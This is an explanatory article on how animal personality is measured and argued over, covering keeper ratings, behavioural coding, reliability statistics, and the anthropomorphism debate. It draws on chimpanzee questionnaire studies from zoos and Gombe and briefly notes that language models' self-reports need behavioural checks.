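# Animal personality research as a precedent for assessing non-human subjects

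## What animal personality researchers measure, and how

Animal personality researchers study lasting differences in behaviour between individuals of the same species. Psychologists and biologists have described such differences in more than a hundred species, from chimpanzees and dogs to fish and spiders. Research on human personality relies heavily on questionnaires that people fill in about themselves. Animals cannot do this, so researchers have to work from what people have seen them do.

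Suppose a keeper who has looked after a chimpanzee called Mona for six years gives her 6 out of 7 on the item "fearful". This is a trait rating, a score that someone who knows the animal gives it on a descriptive word. A researcher who has never met Mona then puts an unfamiliar plastic crate into her enclosure on ten mornings and records that she backs away from it on eight of them. This is behavioural coding, which means recording defined acts by count, duration or delay, with as little interpretation as possible. Presenting the crate is also a standardized behavioural test, because every other chimpanzee in the zoo meets the same crate in the same way. Coding does not require a test, so the researcher could also sit outside the enclosure and count how often Mona grooms her neighbours.

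A person does the scoring in both rating and coding. *Rating vs. Coding in Animal Personality Research* (2010), which applied both methods to a group of ten small primates, distinguishes ratings, which rest on the rater's past experience with the animal, from codings, which rest on what the animal is doing now, in one particular context. Coders try hard to record only that behavior. The biologist Alison Bell, who studies three-spined sticklebacks, told Scienceline that she divides the tank into a grid and records which sections each fish enters. Some fish swim up and down in the same few sections, while others visit many. Bell may call the wider-ranging pattern "exploratory behavior", but she won't call a fish curious or brave.

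### Traits, correlations and factors

Both of Mona's numbers are meant as evidence about a personality trait, a lasting difference between individuals in how they tend to behave. A chimpanzee is fearful if it shrinks from most new things year after year, and more than its companions do. Panicking once in a thunderstorm shows only that it was frightened at the time. Researchers treat a trait as a latent variable, which they infer from acts, test results or ratings because they cannot measure it directly. Weiss (2017), in *A human model for primate personality*, compares it to the way the ethologist Robert Hinde thought of rank in a monkey group. An observer infers rank from many encounters in which one monkey gives way to another.

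Whether two measures point to the same trait is a question about correlation. Here are invented scores for Mona and three companions.

| Chimpanzee | Keeper A, "fearful" (1–7) | Keeper B, "fearful" (1–7) | Retreats in ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mona | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Kip | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Lulu | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Otto | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A correlation coefficient runs from +1, where two sets of scores rise together in a perfectly straight line, through 0, where they have no such relation, to −1, where one falls as the other rises. The two keepers' ratings correlate at 0.90. Keeper A's ratings and the retreats correlate at 0.81, which is lower mainly because Kip was rated as fearful yet retreated less often than Lulu. If Keeper B had given every animal one point more, the 0.90 would not change, because a correlation depends on how the animals compare with one another, not on the general level of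 the scores. In a small group, one animal can change the correlation a lot, and many animal studies have only a dozen or two subjects. If Mona had retreated once instead of eight times, the 0.81 would have dropped to −0.12.

The keepers' agreement is an example of reliability, the degree to which a measure gives the same result when repeated. Interrater reliability is the agreement between different raters judging the same animals, and test-retest reliability is the agreement between results from the same measure on two occasions. Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, the keepers may agree about Mona because both heard the same story about her in the staff room. Her retreats are an imperfect check on that, since she may simply dislike that crate. Researchers have no perfect measure of fearfulness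 to compare the others against, so they have to combine evidence from several imperfect ones.

A good fearfulness rating should correlate with other signs of fear (convergent validity) and not with things unrelated to fear (discriminant validity). The thesis *Scale development and construct validation of a chimpanzee rating scale* compared a new six-dimension scale with measures including the animals' reactions to a novel stimulus, their general behaviour, their injuries and illnesses, and their levels of the stress hormone cortisol. It found some evidence of discriminant validity but a lack of evidence for convergent validity.

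Researchers often use factor analysis when raters have scored animals on dozens of words. Chimpanzees that score high on "fearful" will probably score high on "timid" and low on "bold". Factor analysis looks for a smaller number of underlying dimensions that could account for the correlations between all the items. In the simplest version, an animal's score on an item equals the animal's position on the dimension multiplied by a number called the item's loading, plus a remainder specific to that item. If "fearful" has a loading of 0.8 and "timid" has a loading of 0.7, and the two items share nothing else, they should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. The analysis doesn't produce a name for the dimension, so the researcher chooses one based on which items load heavily on it. Much of the later argument in the field is about these names.

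In people, this procedure has led most psychologists to five broad dimensions, the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and other negative feelings) and openness to experience. Researchers disputed the number for a long time. Some preferred three, some now argue for a sixth dimension, honesty-humility, and the five may not hold in some indigenous societies. Weiss recounts that there is also much evidence for human traits besides factor analysis. People's ratings of themselves largely agree with ratings by their friends and relatives, and raters who know the person well agree more closely. Individuals keep roughly the same position relative to others over the years. Twin studies find a genetic component, and scores are associated with later outcomes such as success at work, health and length of life. Animal researchers have adopted nearly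 all of these checks, but they have no self-ratings to compare with the ratings of others.

### From Pavlov's dogs to Gosling's review

The study of animal personality is about as old as the study of human personality. Uher and Asendorpf (2008) trace behavioural studies back to Ivan Pavlov in 1906, and point out that the first people to rate and test chimpanzees were contemporaries of Gordon Allport and William Stern, two founders of human personality psychology. Pavlov, a Russian physiologist, came to the subject by accident when some dogs he had picked for their liveliness fell asleep during his experiments on conditioned reflexes, while others cowered at any unexpected noise. He attributed this to differences in how readily their nervous systems became excited or inhibited, and sorted the dogs into the four temperaments of ancient medicine: sanguine, melancholic, phlegmatic and choleric.

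In the United States, the psychologist Robert Yerkes collected portraits of individual animals. *Individuality, Temperament, and Genius in Animals*, an early essay of this kind in Natural History, describes two male monkeys, Skirrl and Jimmie, who were given the same hammer, nails and board. Skirrl drove nails into the board, while Jimmie threw the hammer into a corner, scattered the nails and tore the board apart with his teeth. The essay contains many such anecdotes and credits Skirrl with mechanical "genius", but it gives a second observer no way to check that judgment. It also cautions that individuality may be no greater in monkeys than in crows, pigs or rats, and that people may notice it more in monkeys only because they feel akin to them.

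Yerkes was also a leading figure in human intelligence testing, so the primate laboratory he founded at Yale had expertise in measurement. Meredith Crawford, working there, published the first rating scale for young chimpanzees in 1938. Six people rated the animals on 44 multiple-choice items. Crawford dropped the items on which raters disagreed and merged those that overlapped. For each of the 22 that remained, the rater placed the animal on a line between two extremes, such as silent and boisterous. Most items had reliabilities above 0.7, both between raters and from one year to the next. Oddly, raters agreed least on the items closest to plain behaviour, such as the amount of movement, and most on those that required inference, such as the animal's desire to please. Crawford recognised that the raters worked together and may have come to share impressions of each animal partly by talking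 about it.

Donald Hebb began studying chimpanzee temperament at the same laboratories in the 1940s. In *Emotion In Man And Animal* (1946), he recounts that the staff spent two years trying to describe the adult chimpanzees purely by recording what they did, and ended up with an almost endless list of acts in which they could find no order. Yet a few everyday words about an animal's emotions and attitudes were enough for a newcomer to handle it safely. Hebb then worked out which patterns of behavior the staff were describing with these words. They said "fear" when a chimpanzee avoided a specific thing or place, perhaps strongly, and "nervousness" when it was temporarily easier to startle than usual. "Shyness" meant that it avoided a person or another chimpanzee but did not avoid familiar ones to the same degree, so an observer who saw a single retreat could not call it shyness without knowing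 how the animal behaved with those it knew.

This is an argument for ratings, since a rater can draw on years of context that a count of retreats leaves out. But Hebb also found that the raters had made a mistake. The staff agreed that the friendly chimpanzee Bimba attacked people out of anger and that another, Pati, attacked out of hatred. They thought Bimba's attacks were open and provoked, while Pati's were stealthy. When somebody kept a record, the difference disappeared. Bimba made more attacks without visible cause than Pati did, and fairly often lured people within reach by seeming friendly. The labels reflected how each animal behaved between attacks, and the staff had misremembered the attacks in ways that fit the labels. The old dispute over anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to non-human subjects, is about whether human words of this kind belong in animal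 science at all.

For a generation, few researchers followed Crawford and Hebb. In 1972 Arnold Chamove, Hans Eysenck and Harry Harlow applied factor analysis to the recorded behaviour of 168 young rhesus macaques. From 1978 Joan Stevenson-Hinde and colleagues published a series of studies in which observers rated the rhesus macaques in a colony year after year. The observers scored each animal on seven-point items, each with a behavioural definition. Two dimensions emerged from the ratings, confident to fearful and active to slow, and a third, sociable to solitary, emerged after the researchers added more social items.

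The group also studied real monkeys the way the zoo studied Mona. In *Individual Differences in Young Rhesus Monkeys*, Stevenson-Hinde, Stillwell-Barnes and Zunz (1980) tested monkeys away from their colony, at one year old with their mothers and at two and a half alone. They presented a plastic ball, a piece of fruit and a mirror in an unfamiliar cage, and timed what the monkey did. The tests were reliable in the short run, with scores correlating at 0.50 to 0.79 when the researchers retested the one-year-olds two days later. Between the two ages, however, no measure showed a significant positive correlation, and monkeys that spent longer looking at the mirror at one year tended to spend less time looking at it at two and a half (−0.66). Two observers had also rated the monkeys in the colony for confidence, excitability and sociability. Of the 18 correlations between these ratings and the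 test measures at one year, four were significant among the 11 males and none among the 11 females.

Only four of the 36 correlations were significant, and chance alone would produce about two. The largest (0.83) is also puzzling, because males rated as more confident took longer to touch the banana. One would expect the opposite if hesitation in a strange place were a sign of a fearful monkey. The ratings summarized behavior at home among familiar companions, while the tests recorded how a young animal behaved in an empty building, so both can be reliable and still measure different things.

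By the end of the 1990s there were enough scattered studies to review. Gosling and John (1999), in *Personality dimensions in nonhuman animals*, complained that there was no unified body of research, and provisionally organized 19 studies of 12 species using the Big Five plus dominance and activity. Gosling (2001), in *From mice to men*, concluded that ratings of animals were generally reliable and had some validity, but that species were hard to compare because researchers lacked standard descriptive terms. The number of publications grew greatly after that review.

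### Two traditions

Much of this growth came from behavioural ecology, the branch of biology that explains behaviour by its effects on survival and reproduction. Behavioural ecologists used to calculate the best way for an animal to behave in given conditions and treat individual departures from it as noise. In 1976 Felicity Huntingford reported that individual sticklebacks differed consistently in aggression, across stages of the breeding cycle and towards different intruders, and that the more aggressive fish were also more likely to explore new surroundings. Such persistent differences need explaining, because if one level of aggression were best, we would expect natural selection to have brought every fish to it.

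Ecologists usually measure one or two behaviours several times in each of many individuals, then work out how much of the variation comes from lasting differences between animals. Comparative psychologists, who study animal minds and behaviour across species, follow the tradition of Crawford and Stevenson-Hinde. They gather data on many traits at once, mostly through ratings, and look for the underlying dimensions. Weiss suggests that ecologists took their experiments from research on temperament in human infants partly because they distrusted "subjective" measures. He adds that the infant methods seem to go back to Hebb's work with chimpanzees, so the two traditions share an origin.

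Animal personality researchers do not all mean the same thing by personality. *Terminology use in animal personality research* gives the ecologists' definition as repeatable variation in behaviour among individuals. By that definition a single behaviour is enough, so a stickleback that reliably visits more of its tank than other sticklebacks do has a personality. A comparative psychologist would treat that behaviour as one measure of a trait that might belong to a broader dimension. Adolphs and Xu would reserve the word for animals whose behaviour lets us infer a rich enough set of psychological processes, such as emotion and cognition. *Broader horizons for animal personality research* (2014) reports a broad consensus on the definition, but that consensus is within behavioural ecology, where most work has concentrated on five traits: boldness, exploration, activity, aggressiveness and sociability.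 The same word can therefore rest on very different evidence. For example, "bold" may be based on the seconds an animal spent near a new object in one article and on a keeper's opinion in another.

Unlike chimpanzees, language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) can fill in any personality questionnaire and discuss their answers at length. But their fluent descriptions of themselves may not match their behavior. Even people don't judge all their own traits equally well. One study that Weiss cites found that people judged their own neuroticism more accurately than others did, while others judged their openness more accurately. Researchers therefore need evidence other than self-reports for language models as well as for chimpanzees.

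## The charge of anthropomorphism and the replies to it

A keeper who calls Mona "fearful" is using a word she learned from hearing people describe one another. Critics have long called this anthropomorphism, but they object to different things. Some doubt that Mona differs from her companions in any lasting way, in which case there is no trait to rate. Some suspect the keepers of projection, perhaps because people expect small, wide-eyed animals like Mona to be timid. Others agree with the keepers that Mona backs away from new things more than her companions do, but object to the word "fearful" because it suggests that a feeling like human fear is the cause, when poor eyesight or one bad experience with a crate might be enough to explain her behavior.

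Evidence against one of these charges may not answer another. If two keepers who have never met give Mona the same score, they are probably responding to something about her, but their agreement doesn't show why she retreats. A critic concerned only with causes can therefore accept every reliability figure in the field without dropping the charge.

### What Morgan's canon forbids

Critics who worry about causes usually appeal to Morgan's canon. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan wrote that we must never explain an action "as the outcome of the exercise of a higher psychical faculty" if we can explain it by "one which stands lower in the psychological scale". His fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. A visitor who saw only the result might have thought that Tony understood latches. But Tony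 had first lifted the latch by accident and then improved with practice, so trial and error was enough to explain the trick.

In a later edition Morgan replaced "faculty" with "processes" and added a qualification that people often leave out. The canon "by no means excludes" an explanation by higher processes "if we already have independent evidence" that the animal has them. If other experiments had shown that Tony could work out simple mechanisms, the canon would allow that explanation of how he opened the gate.

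Many textbooks wrongly present the canon as advice to choose the simplest explanation. Thomas (2019), in *Morgan's Canon*, reports that of 32 history of psychology textbooks checked, 18 made this mistake and only three gave a generally accurate account. Morgan thought that "the animal reasoned it out" was often the simpler explanation, and warned that simplicity "is no necessary criterion of its truth". For example, a sudden crack in the earth would be a simpler explanation of the Grand Canyon than ages of wear by the river.

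The canon also doesn't forbid people to interpret animals by analogy with themselves. Morgan thought they had no alternative. He compared the psychologist to a thinking chronometer that can explain other timepieces only in terms of its own spring and balance wheel. This works well enough for other chronometers, but a kitchen clock runs on weights and a pendulum, so the chronometer shouldn't be dogmatic about how it works. Other vertebrates are more like the chronometers, and insects are more like the kitchen clock.

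The canon also needs an argument, since "lower" does not simply mean "more likely". In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) trace Morgan's argument to two assumptions about evolution. The first is that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and the second is that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty already produces a behaviour, that behaviour is no sign of the extra advantage the higher faculty would have needed to evolve. Clatterbuck and Sober reject the general view among philosophers that this argument is fatally flawed, though their main aim is not to defend the canon.

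Morgan's canon concerns the kind of process behind an action, whereas a trait rating compares individuals. Mona can be more fearful than Otto whether she retreats because she reasons about danger, has been conditioned or startles easily. The canon therefore doesn't affect whether the two animals differ or whether a keeper can see the difference. It matters more when the keeper calls Mona "jealous" or "vengeful", because those words suggest that she compares herself with others or remembers a wrong.

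### Kennedy and Wynne

The British entomologist John Kennedy (1992) thought that the behaviourists, who wanted psychology to deal only with observable behaviour, had almost eliminated open anthropomorphism. In *The New Anthropomorphism* he warned that a different form had replaced it, one that is harder to avoid because researchers do not intend it and are mostly unaware of it. A biologist who would never write that a rat feels hopeful may still write that it is "searching" for food, and then treat the word as an explanation of the rat's movements.

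Kennedy also suggested that natural selection may have built anthropomorphism into us because it helped people predict and control animals. This is a problem for anyone who defends trait words as useful, because a way of talking can help people predict well and still be wrong about causes. For example, sailors navigated successfully for centuries by treating the stars as if they circled the earth.

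The psychologist Clive Wynne, in *What are Animals*, rejects even the careful forms of anthropomorphism. He does not oppose studying animal minds, but he argues that the field will make good progress only once it gets rid of "pre-scientific notions" such as anthropomorphism, and that reintroducing anthropomorphism risks "bringing back the dirty bathwater as we rescue the baby".

Some replies accuse the critics of making unexamined assumptions themselves. *Anthropomorphism and animal welfare revisited*, a response in the journal Animal Welfare, argues that Kennedy applied a double standard, since he feared the damage that false assumptions do to science, yet his own views may depend on some. Karlsson (2012), in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, reports that scholars in human-animal studies worry about "mechanomorphism", or projecting the properties of machines onto animals. Calling Mona's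 retreat a reflex is also a claim about its cause, and it needs evidence as much as calling it fear does. Karlsson also notes, however, that the resistance to machine analogies has sometimes become as categorical as the older resistance to human ones.

Kennedy and Wynne can both accept that individual animals differ, because they mainly object to how those differences are explained. A researcher can partly answer their objection by giving each item a behavioural definition, as Stevenson-Hinde and colleagues did for their macaques, and by making no claim about what produces the behaviour.

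### Hebb's defence of everyday words

Hebb had already taken roughly this position in 1946, when he reported that the staff's emotional words were a better guide to the Yerkes chimpanzees than two years of neutral records. He defined an emotion as a state of the nervous system, inferred from behaviour, that makes certain kinds of action more likely. He did not claim that the animals had human feelings, and he thought it futile to discuss emotion in terms of elaborate conscious processes.

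The staff used these words selectively. They declined to name an emotion more often than they named one, even though people had observed all but two of the colony's 30 adolescent and adult chimpanzees daily for between 6 and 19 years. A chimpanzee called Frank, whom everyone trusted, once spent two or three minutes getting a good grip on an attendant's forearm in an apparently friendly way, then began to bite it. The staff discussed the attack repeatedly without settling on an emotion behind it. Another chimpanzee, Shorty, turned violent as people approached but calmed down almost at once if they let him examine their skin or clothing. After two years, no one would name his attitude. If the staff had simply been projecting human motives, they could have attributed spite or attention-seeking to either animal. Their restraint is some evidence that they were not projecting, although the same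 people misremembered how Bimba and Pati attacked.

Hebb also showed how to turn an impression into something others can check. He presented a series of objects to the chimpanzee Soda in a box with a hinged lid, and gave her food before and after each one. At first she shrank from the objects that frightened other chimpanzees. Later she took her food, walked without apparent haste to a spot about ten feet away and sat watching the infants next door. On any one trial she might have been bored rather than afraid. But she did this only in that situation, and she still openly avoided the most frightening objects. Twice the lid fell by accident, and both times she jumped back from a noise that would have startled her less at other times, which we would not expect of a bored animal. Two accidents are not much evidence, but a sceptic could repeat the observation.

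The claim about prediction is weaker than it first appears because Hebb gives no count of correct predictions and does not compare newcomers who knew the staff's descriptions with newcomers who had studied the neutral records. The failure to find any order in those records may also reflect the method of analysis, since Chamove, Eysenck and Harlow later extracted dimensions from the recorded behaviour of macaques.

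If the words did help newcomers avoid bites, the chimpanzees must have differed in lasting ways, which answers the charge that there are no traits. That success also counts against pure projection, although "Pati hates people" may have been useful only because it meant that Pati had attacked people before. It does not establish why Pati attacked, because a keeper who stays out of reach is safe whether the cause is hatred or habit. Morgan had made the same point about farmers, gamekeepers and horse-breakers. He thought their human-like interpretations of animals were amply sufficient for practical purposes but not for science. Hebb was also cautious about causes. He suspected that many traditional distinctions between emotions reflect the circumstances rather than the mechanism, and guessed that there might be as few as three basic modes: aggression, flight and non-violent approach.

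### De Waal, Burghardt and Weiss

The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for the opposite error, a refusal, in advance of the evidence, to see human-like characteristics in animals or animal-like ones in ourselves. He argues that because humans and chimpanzees have a recent common ancestor, if they behave alike in similar circumstances, they probably inherited the same underlying process. Otherwise evolution would have had to produce the same behaviour in two different ways. On this view, the explanation that requires the fewest evolutionary changes may be the one in which the chimpanzee has the more elaborate mind, so parsimony can support either side.

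De Waal's reply is about causes, and it is strongest for apes. It is much weaker for an octopus, whose last common ancestor with us lived more than half a billion years ago. It also depends on our judging correctly that two species are behaving alike. Hebb noted that a screaming chimpanzee may only be welcoming food, and that a sputtering noise with the lips, which sounds derisive to us, is usually friendly. We can't determine from common ancestry whether Mona is more fearful than Otto, or whether her keepers can judge this well.

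In 1991 the ethologist Gordon Burghardt proposed a compromise he called critical anthropomorphism. Researchers may assume that animals have private experiences, as long as they use the assumption as a "heuristic method to formulate research agendas that result in publicly verifiable data", in the definition Wynne quotes. A researcher who assumes that Mona is afraid of the crate might predict that she will be slow to eat beside it and will also shrink from a ladder and a beach ball. If she eats readily beside the crate and ignores the ladder and the ball, the researcher should drop the assumption.

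This is a rule for testing hypotheses, so by itself it refutes none of the three charges. A critic can also ask what the private experience adds, because the same predictions follow if "fear" means only a general readiness to avoid things. The best defence would be to show that researchers who imagine the animal's point of view discover things that others miss. That is an empirical claim, and testing it requires comparing the two ways of working, not just listing successes.

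Weiss complains that critics do not seem to demand the parsimony of Morgan's canon when they describe people. When a colleague leaves a party early, we call her shy without first ruling out every simpler explanation. Hebb had noticed the same double standard. In the experiments of his day, judges who saw a person only briefly or in a photograph agreed poorly about the person's emotion. Hebb replied that the judges did not know these people, and that we recognise an emotion mainly as a departure from how someone usually behaves. He also credited the psychologist Karl Lashley with observing that children can learn the names of their own emotions only if other people can recognise emotions from the outside.

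Critics can reply that people describe their experiences to one another in language, which Morgan regarded as a great advantage of human psychology over the study of animals. These descriptions give us the independent evidence of higher processes in people that the canon requires. Weiss's complaint is more convincing about trait ratings, because a friend's rating of the colleague as shy doesn't establish the cause of her behaviour either. But being stricter about people would also remove the double standard.

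### What the dispute over human traits supplied

Psychologists had in fact held claims about human personality to a strict standard. In 1968 Walter Mischel argued that trait scores rarely correlated above about 0.30 with what people did in a particular situation. A correlation of 0.30 leaves 91 per cent of the variation unexplained. His argument started the person-situation debate, over whether traits or situations matter more for behaviour. According to W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, the claim that behaviour is too inconsistent for traits to exist occupied many personality psychologists for more than two decades.

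One reply was that a single act is a poor measure of personality. If behaviour on one day correlates at *r* with behaviour on another, and every day is an equally good measure, then the average of *k* days should correlate with the average of another *k* days at *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If *r* is only 0.2, averages of ten days should correlate at 0.71. This is a good reason to show Mona the crate on ten mornings rather than one.

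Other critics had argued that traits exist mainly in the minds of the raters. In 1988 Douglas Kenrick and David Funder reviewed seven suspicions from the debate. The table lists them on the left and applies them to Mona's zoo.

| Suspicion about ratings of people | What it would mean at the zoo | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Traits are in the eye of the beholder | Each keeper has a private idea of Mona | Keepers agree about her |
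| Agreement comes from the meanings of words | "Fearful" and "timid" go together only because they are near-synonyms | The ratings also match recorded behaviour |
| Raters guess what is true of most individuals | Both keepers call every chimpanzee playful | Keepers agree on which animals are more playful than others |
| Raters share a false stereotype | Both keepers think small females are fearful | Ratings predict differences among small females |
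| Raters have talked to each other | Both keepers heard the same staff-room story | Keepers who have never met agree |
| Raters see the subject in only one setting | Mona's enclosure is beside a noisy door | The ratings still hold after she moves |
| Consistency is too weak to matter | Knowing Mona's score hardly helps anyone | Scores predict something people care about |

The list made a vague accusation testable. Weiss thinks that trait theories of human personality improved because their supporters responded to criticism with research of this kind. In *Are we barking up the right tree*, Gosling and Vazire (2002) applied the criteria from the debate to animals. They concluded that observers' ratings of animals agree strongly, predict behaviour and real-world outcomes, and do not merely reflect implicit personality theories (the observers' prior beliefs about which traits go together).

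These findings bear on whether animals have traits and whether raters project them. They do not settle what produces the behaviour, because the human debate was mostly about whether trait descriptions are accurate. All the raters of chimpanzees are also human, so they may share a bias about chimpanzees that even complete agreement between them would not reveal, and the human list does not fully cover this difficulty.

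### Evidence that would decide each charge

Researchers have to measure the same animals again after months or years, and in more than one situation, to find out whether a trait exists. If the animals' ranking changes at random each time, the critics are right about that trait in that species. The answer can differ between traits, so a general verdict on "animal personality" would not be very informative.

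Projection is harder to rule out. The most direct check is to compare the ratings with behaviour recorded by someone who has not seen them and who does not influence the animal the way questioners influenced the horse Clever Hans. Researchers have also tested for projection statistically, by comparing ratings of dogs with ratings of people. Differences between species also help test for projection, because raters who imposed a human pattern on every animal should produce the same dimensions for every species. Weiss reports that closely related species, such as white-faced and brown capuchin monkeys, have overlapping but different dimensions. He also reports that the raters' culture makes little difference to the dimensions found in chimpanzees, but this is weaker evidence, since people in every culture might share the same bias.

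To find the cause, researchers need experiments in which the rival explanations predict different results. If Mona has had a bad experience with crates, she should avoid crates and little else. If her eyesight is poor, she should be calmer once she has been able to touch or smell an object. If she has a general tendency to fear, she should also startle easily and hesitate to eat near unfamiliar things, and a drug that reduces anxiety in people might reduce all of these reactions. Such results could show that Mona has a state that works much like human fear. They would not show whether this state feels like anything to her, but a rating of her personality does not depend on that.

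## Ratings of great apes by keepers and researchers

Most researchers who ask people to rate primates use the same questionnaire or one closely based on it. The psychologist James King wrote the first version in the 1990s for chimpanzees in American zoos, and other researchers have since used it in Japan, the Congo, Tanzania and Uganda. Because the items have stayed much the same, researchers can see which results recur when the animals, the raters or the species change.

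### Writing the items and choosing the raters

According to Weiss (2017), *Exploring Factor Space (and Other Adventures) with the Hominoid Personality Questionnaire*, King started with 41 adjectives from a published list of words that mark the human Big Five dimensions, choosing ones that could apply to a chimpanzee. He added "clumsy" and "autistic" because of how chimpanzees behave. He looked for words at both ends of each dimension but found none for the low end of openness, since it is hard to say what an "unimaginative" chimpanzee would do.

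Raters can interpret the same adjective differently. One keeper might call a chimpanzee fearful because she screams at strangers, and another because she sits in a corner. King therefore defined each adjective in one to three sentences about chimpanzee behaviour. A fearful chimpanzee "reacts excessively to real or imagined threats", for example by screaming, grimacing or running away, though the rater still has to decide what counts as excessive.

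The raters are keepers, volunteers and researchers who know the animals. They score each animal on every item from 1 (little or none of the trait) to 7 (an extremely large amount), and are told to judge by what is typical of chimpanzees and not to discuss their ratings. Weiss, Wilson and colleagues (2017) report in *Personality in the chimpanzees of Gombe National Park* that most raters at the Tanzanian park worked at separate desks on opposite sides of a room. This stops raters from copying one another, but it can't remove the influence of what they have already heard from colleagues over the years, which worried Crawford in 1938.

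### Measuring agreement

A correlation compares only two raters at a time. When there are more, researchers use the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in the scores comes from differences between the animals and not from disagreement about them. It needs two quantities. MS_B is larger when the animals differ more in their average scores. MS_E is larger when raters disagree more about particular animals, after allowing for the fact that some raters give everyone higher scores. With *k* raters, the reliability of a single rater's scores is

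(MS_B − MS_E) / (MS_B + (*k* − 1) × MS_E)

and the reliability of the average of all *k* raters is

(MS_B − MS_E) / MS_B.

For the two invented keepers who rated Mona, Kip, Lulu and Otto, MS_B is 5 and MS_E is one third. This gives a reliability of 0.88 for one keeper's ratings and 0.93 for the average of both keepers' ratings.

In two studies, people rating the same chimpanzees agreed only modestly on individual items. *Personality, cognition and behavior in chimpanzees* (Padrell, Riba and colleagues, 2020) reported ratings of 14 chimpanzees on 12 items at Fundació Mona, a Spanish sanctuary. Single-rater reliability averaged 0.38, ranging from 0.19 for "creative" to 0.50 for "aggressive", so on average most of the variation in one person's scores did not reflect differences that the other raters also saw. *Personality in Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* reported a lower mean of 0.26 across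 the items of the 43-item chimpanzee questionnaire.

Averaging the scores of several raters makes them much more reliable. The formula for averaging behaviour over several days, *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), also applies to raters, with *r* as the reliability of one rater and *k* as the number of equally good raters. If one rater has a reliability of 0.38, the average of two has a reliability of 0.76 / 1.38, or about 0.55. With five raters it is 1.90 / 2.52, or about 0.75, and with ten it is 0.86. Padrell and colleagues reported a reliability of 0.77 for the average of their raters.

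Averaging ratings helps because raters make different errors. If one keeper scores Mona too high after seeing her on a bad day and another scores her too low because he only works mornings, their errors partly cancel in the average. If the errors are independent, averaging the scores of *k* raters divides the error variance by *k* and leaves the real differences between the animals unchanged.

Averaging over more raters does not remove a mistake they all share, and the intraclass correlation treats that mistake as a difference between the animals. Suppose 0.30 of the 0.38 comes from real differences in fearfulness and 0.08 from a shared false belief that small chimpanzees are timid. With enough raters, the reliability of the average ratings would approach 1, but about a fifth of the variation in those averages (0.08 / 0.38) would still come from the false belief.

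### Six dimensions in zoo chimpanzees

Researchers then discard the items on which raters agree too little, average the remaining scores for each animal and look for personality dimensions. They disagree about where to set the threshold for agreement. In *Personality, Stereotypy, and Responses to Crate Entry in Captive Giant Pandas* (2025), Li, Fan and colleagues dropped every trait with an intraclass correlation below 0.5. Weiss keeps any item above zero, which he admits some people find "shockingly liberal". He argues that a low figure may mean only that a trait is rare. The heritability of stomach cancer, for example, is about 1 per cent, but it was still distinguishable from zero in a study of 9.6 million Swedes. He also expects items that are pure noise to drop out later, because they are unlikely to correlate with anything. His threshold is a reasonable way to avoid discarding traits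 too early, but it does not justify trusting an animal's score on a single item with low agreement.

To decide how many dimensions to keep, Weiss also analyses sets of random numbers with the same number of animals and items as the real data. He discards any dimension that accounts for no more variation than the random sets usually produce.

King and Figueredo (1997), in *The Five-Factor Model plus Dominance in Chimpanzee Personality*, analysed ratings of 100 zoo chimpanzees on the 43 adjectives and found six dimensions. Five resembled the human Big Five, and they named the sixth, which was the largest, Dominance. Chimpanzees with high Dominance scores are independent, decisive, persistent and bullying, and those with low scores are fearful, timid, cautious and dependent. Mona's 6 for "fearful" would therefore lower her Dominance score, whereas in a person it would be a sign of neuroticism.

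King and Figueredo measured agreement with a different coefficient, so their values for individual adjectives, which ranged from 0.55 to 0.81, are not directly comparable with the figures from Fundació Mona. They found no significant differences between zoos in how the items correlated, which makes it less likely that the dimensions came from the habits of one zoo's staff. Their conclusion that humans and chimpanzees have profoundly similar personality structures is more open to question, because the items were taken largely from the Big Five and may favour dimensions that resemble it.

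So many of the questionnaire's items had gone into Dominance that only three were left for Neuroticism and two for Openness. King, Weiss and Kay Farmer then compared 74 other zoo chimpanzees with 43 in a sanctuary in the Republic of the Congo. They found Dominance, Extraversion, Conscientiousness and Agreeableness in both groups, but Neuroticism and Openness did not appear clearly because they had so few items. Weiss then added "anxious", "vulnerable", "cool", "curious" and "conventional" for a study of orangutans. The orangutans seemed to have no separate Conscientiousness dimension. Weiss wondered whether the questionnaire was the cause, so he added six more words, including "distractible" and "quitting". He called the new 54-item version the Hominoid Personality Questionnaire, a name he now considers "rather grandiose" because he was studying only chimpanzees and orangutans at the time.

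### The chimpanzees of Gombe

In the zoo studies, people rated captive animals that depended on them for food. At Gombe, the raters were 18 Tanzanian field assistants who had followed wild chimpanzees through the forest, some for up to 35 years. Starting in 2010, they rated 128 chimpanzees, about half of which had already died. To reduce the raters' workload, Weiss and colleagues cut the questionnaire to 24 items and had them translated into Swahili. The translation used the same adjective, *mbunifu*, for "innovative" and "inventive", but with different definitions. Weiss and colleagues changed one of the labels for raters of the Mitumba community but not for raters of the Kasekela community. The repeated word does not seem to have made the answers more alike, because the two items correlated less in Kasekela (0.22) than in Mitumba (0.53).

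Agreement between raters was poor compared with the zoo studies. Five of the 24 items did not have a reliability above zero, the minimum for keeping an item. Scores on the six dimensions combine several items and should be more reliable than any one of them, but their median single-rater reliability was only 0.18 in Kasekela and 0.22 in Mitumba. Starting from 0.18, it would take 14 raters to reach a reliability of 0.75, compared with five raters starting from 0.38. Gombe chimpanzees had three or four raters each on average.

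Each assistant rated between 21 and 43 animals, and this workload may partly explain the low agreement. Some also remembered a different period of a chimpanzee's life than their colleagues did. Experience seems to have helped, as median agreement was 0.25 among older, retired assistants and 0.16 among younger ones who were still employed. One man accidentally rated the same chimpanzee twice, three days apart, and his two sets of 24 scores correlated at only 0.66. Such inconsistency would limit how closely his ratings could match anyone else's.

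The dimensions also changed with the method of analysis. Weiss and colleagues therefore stopped trying to derive dimensions from these data and scored the animals on the six dimensions from earlier studies of captive chimpanzees. This is a sensible way to use the ratings, but it means later results from Gombe do not independently confirm that there are six dimensions.

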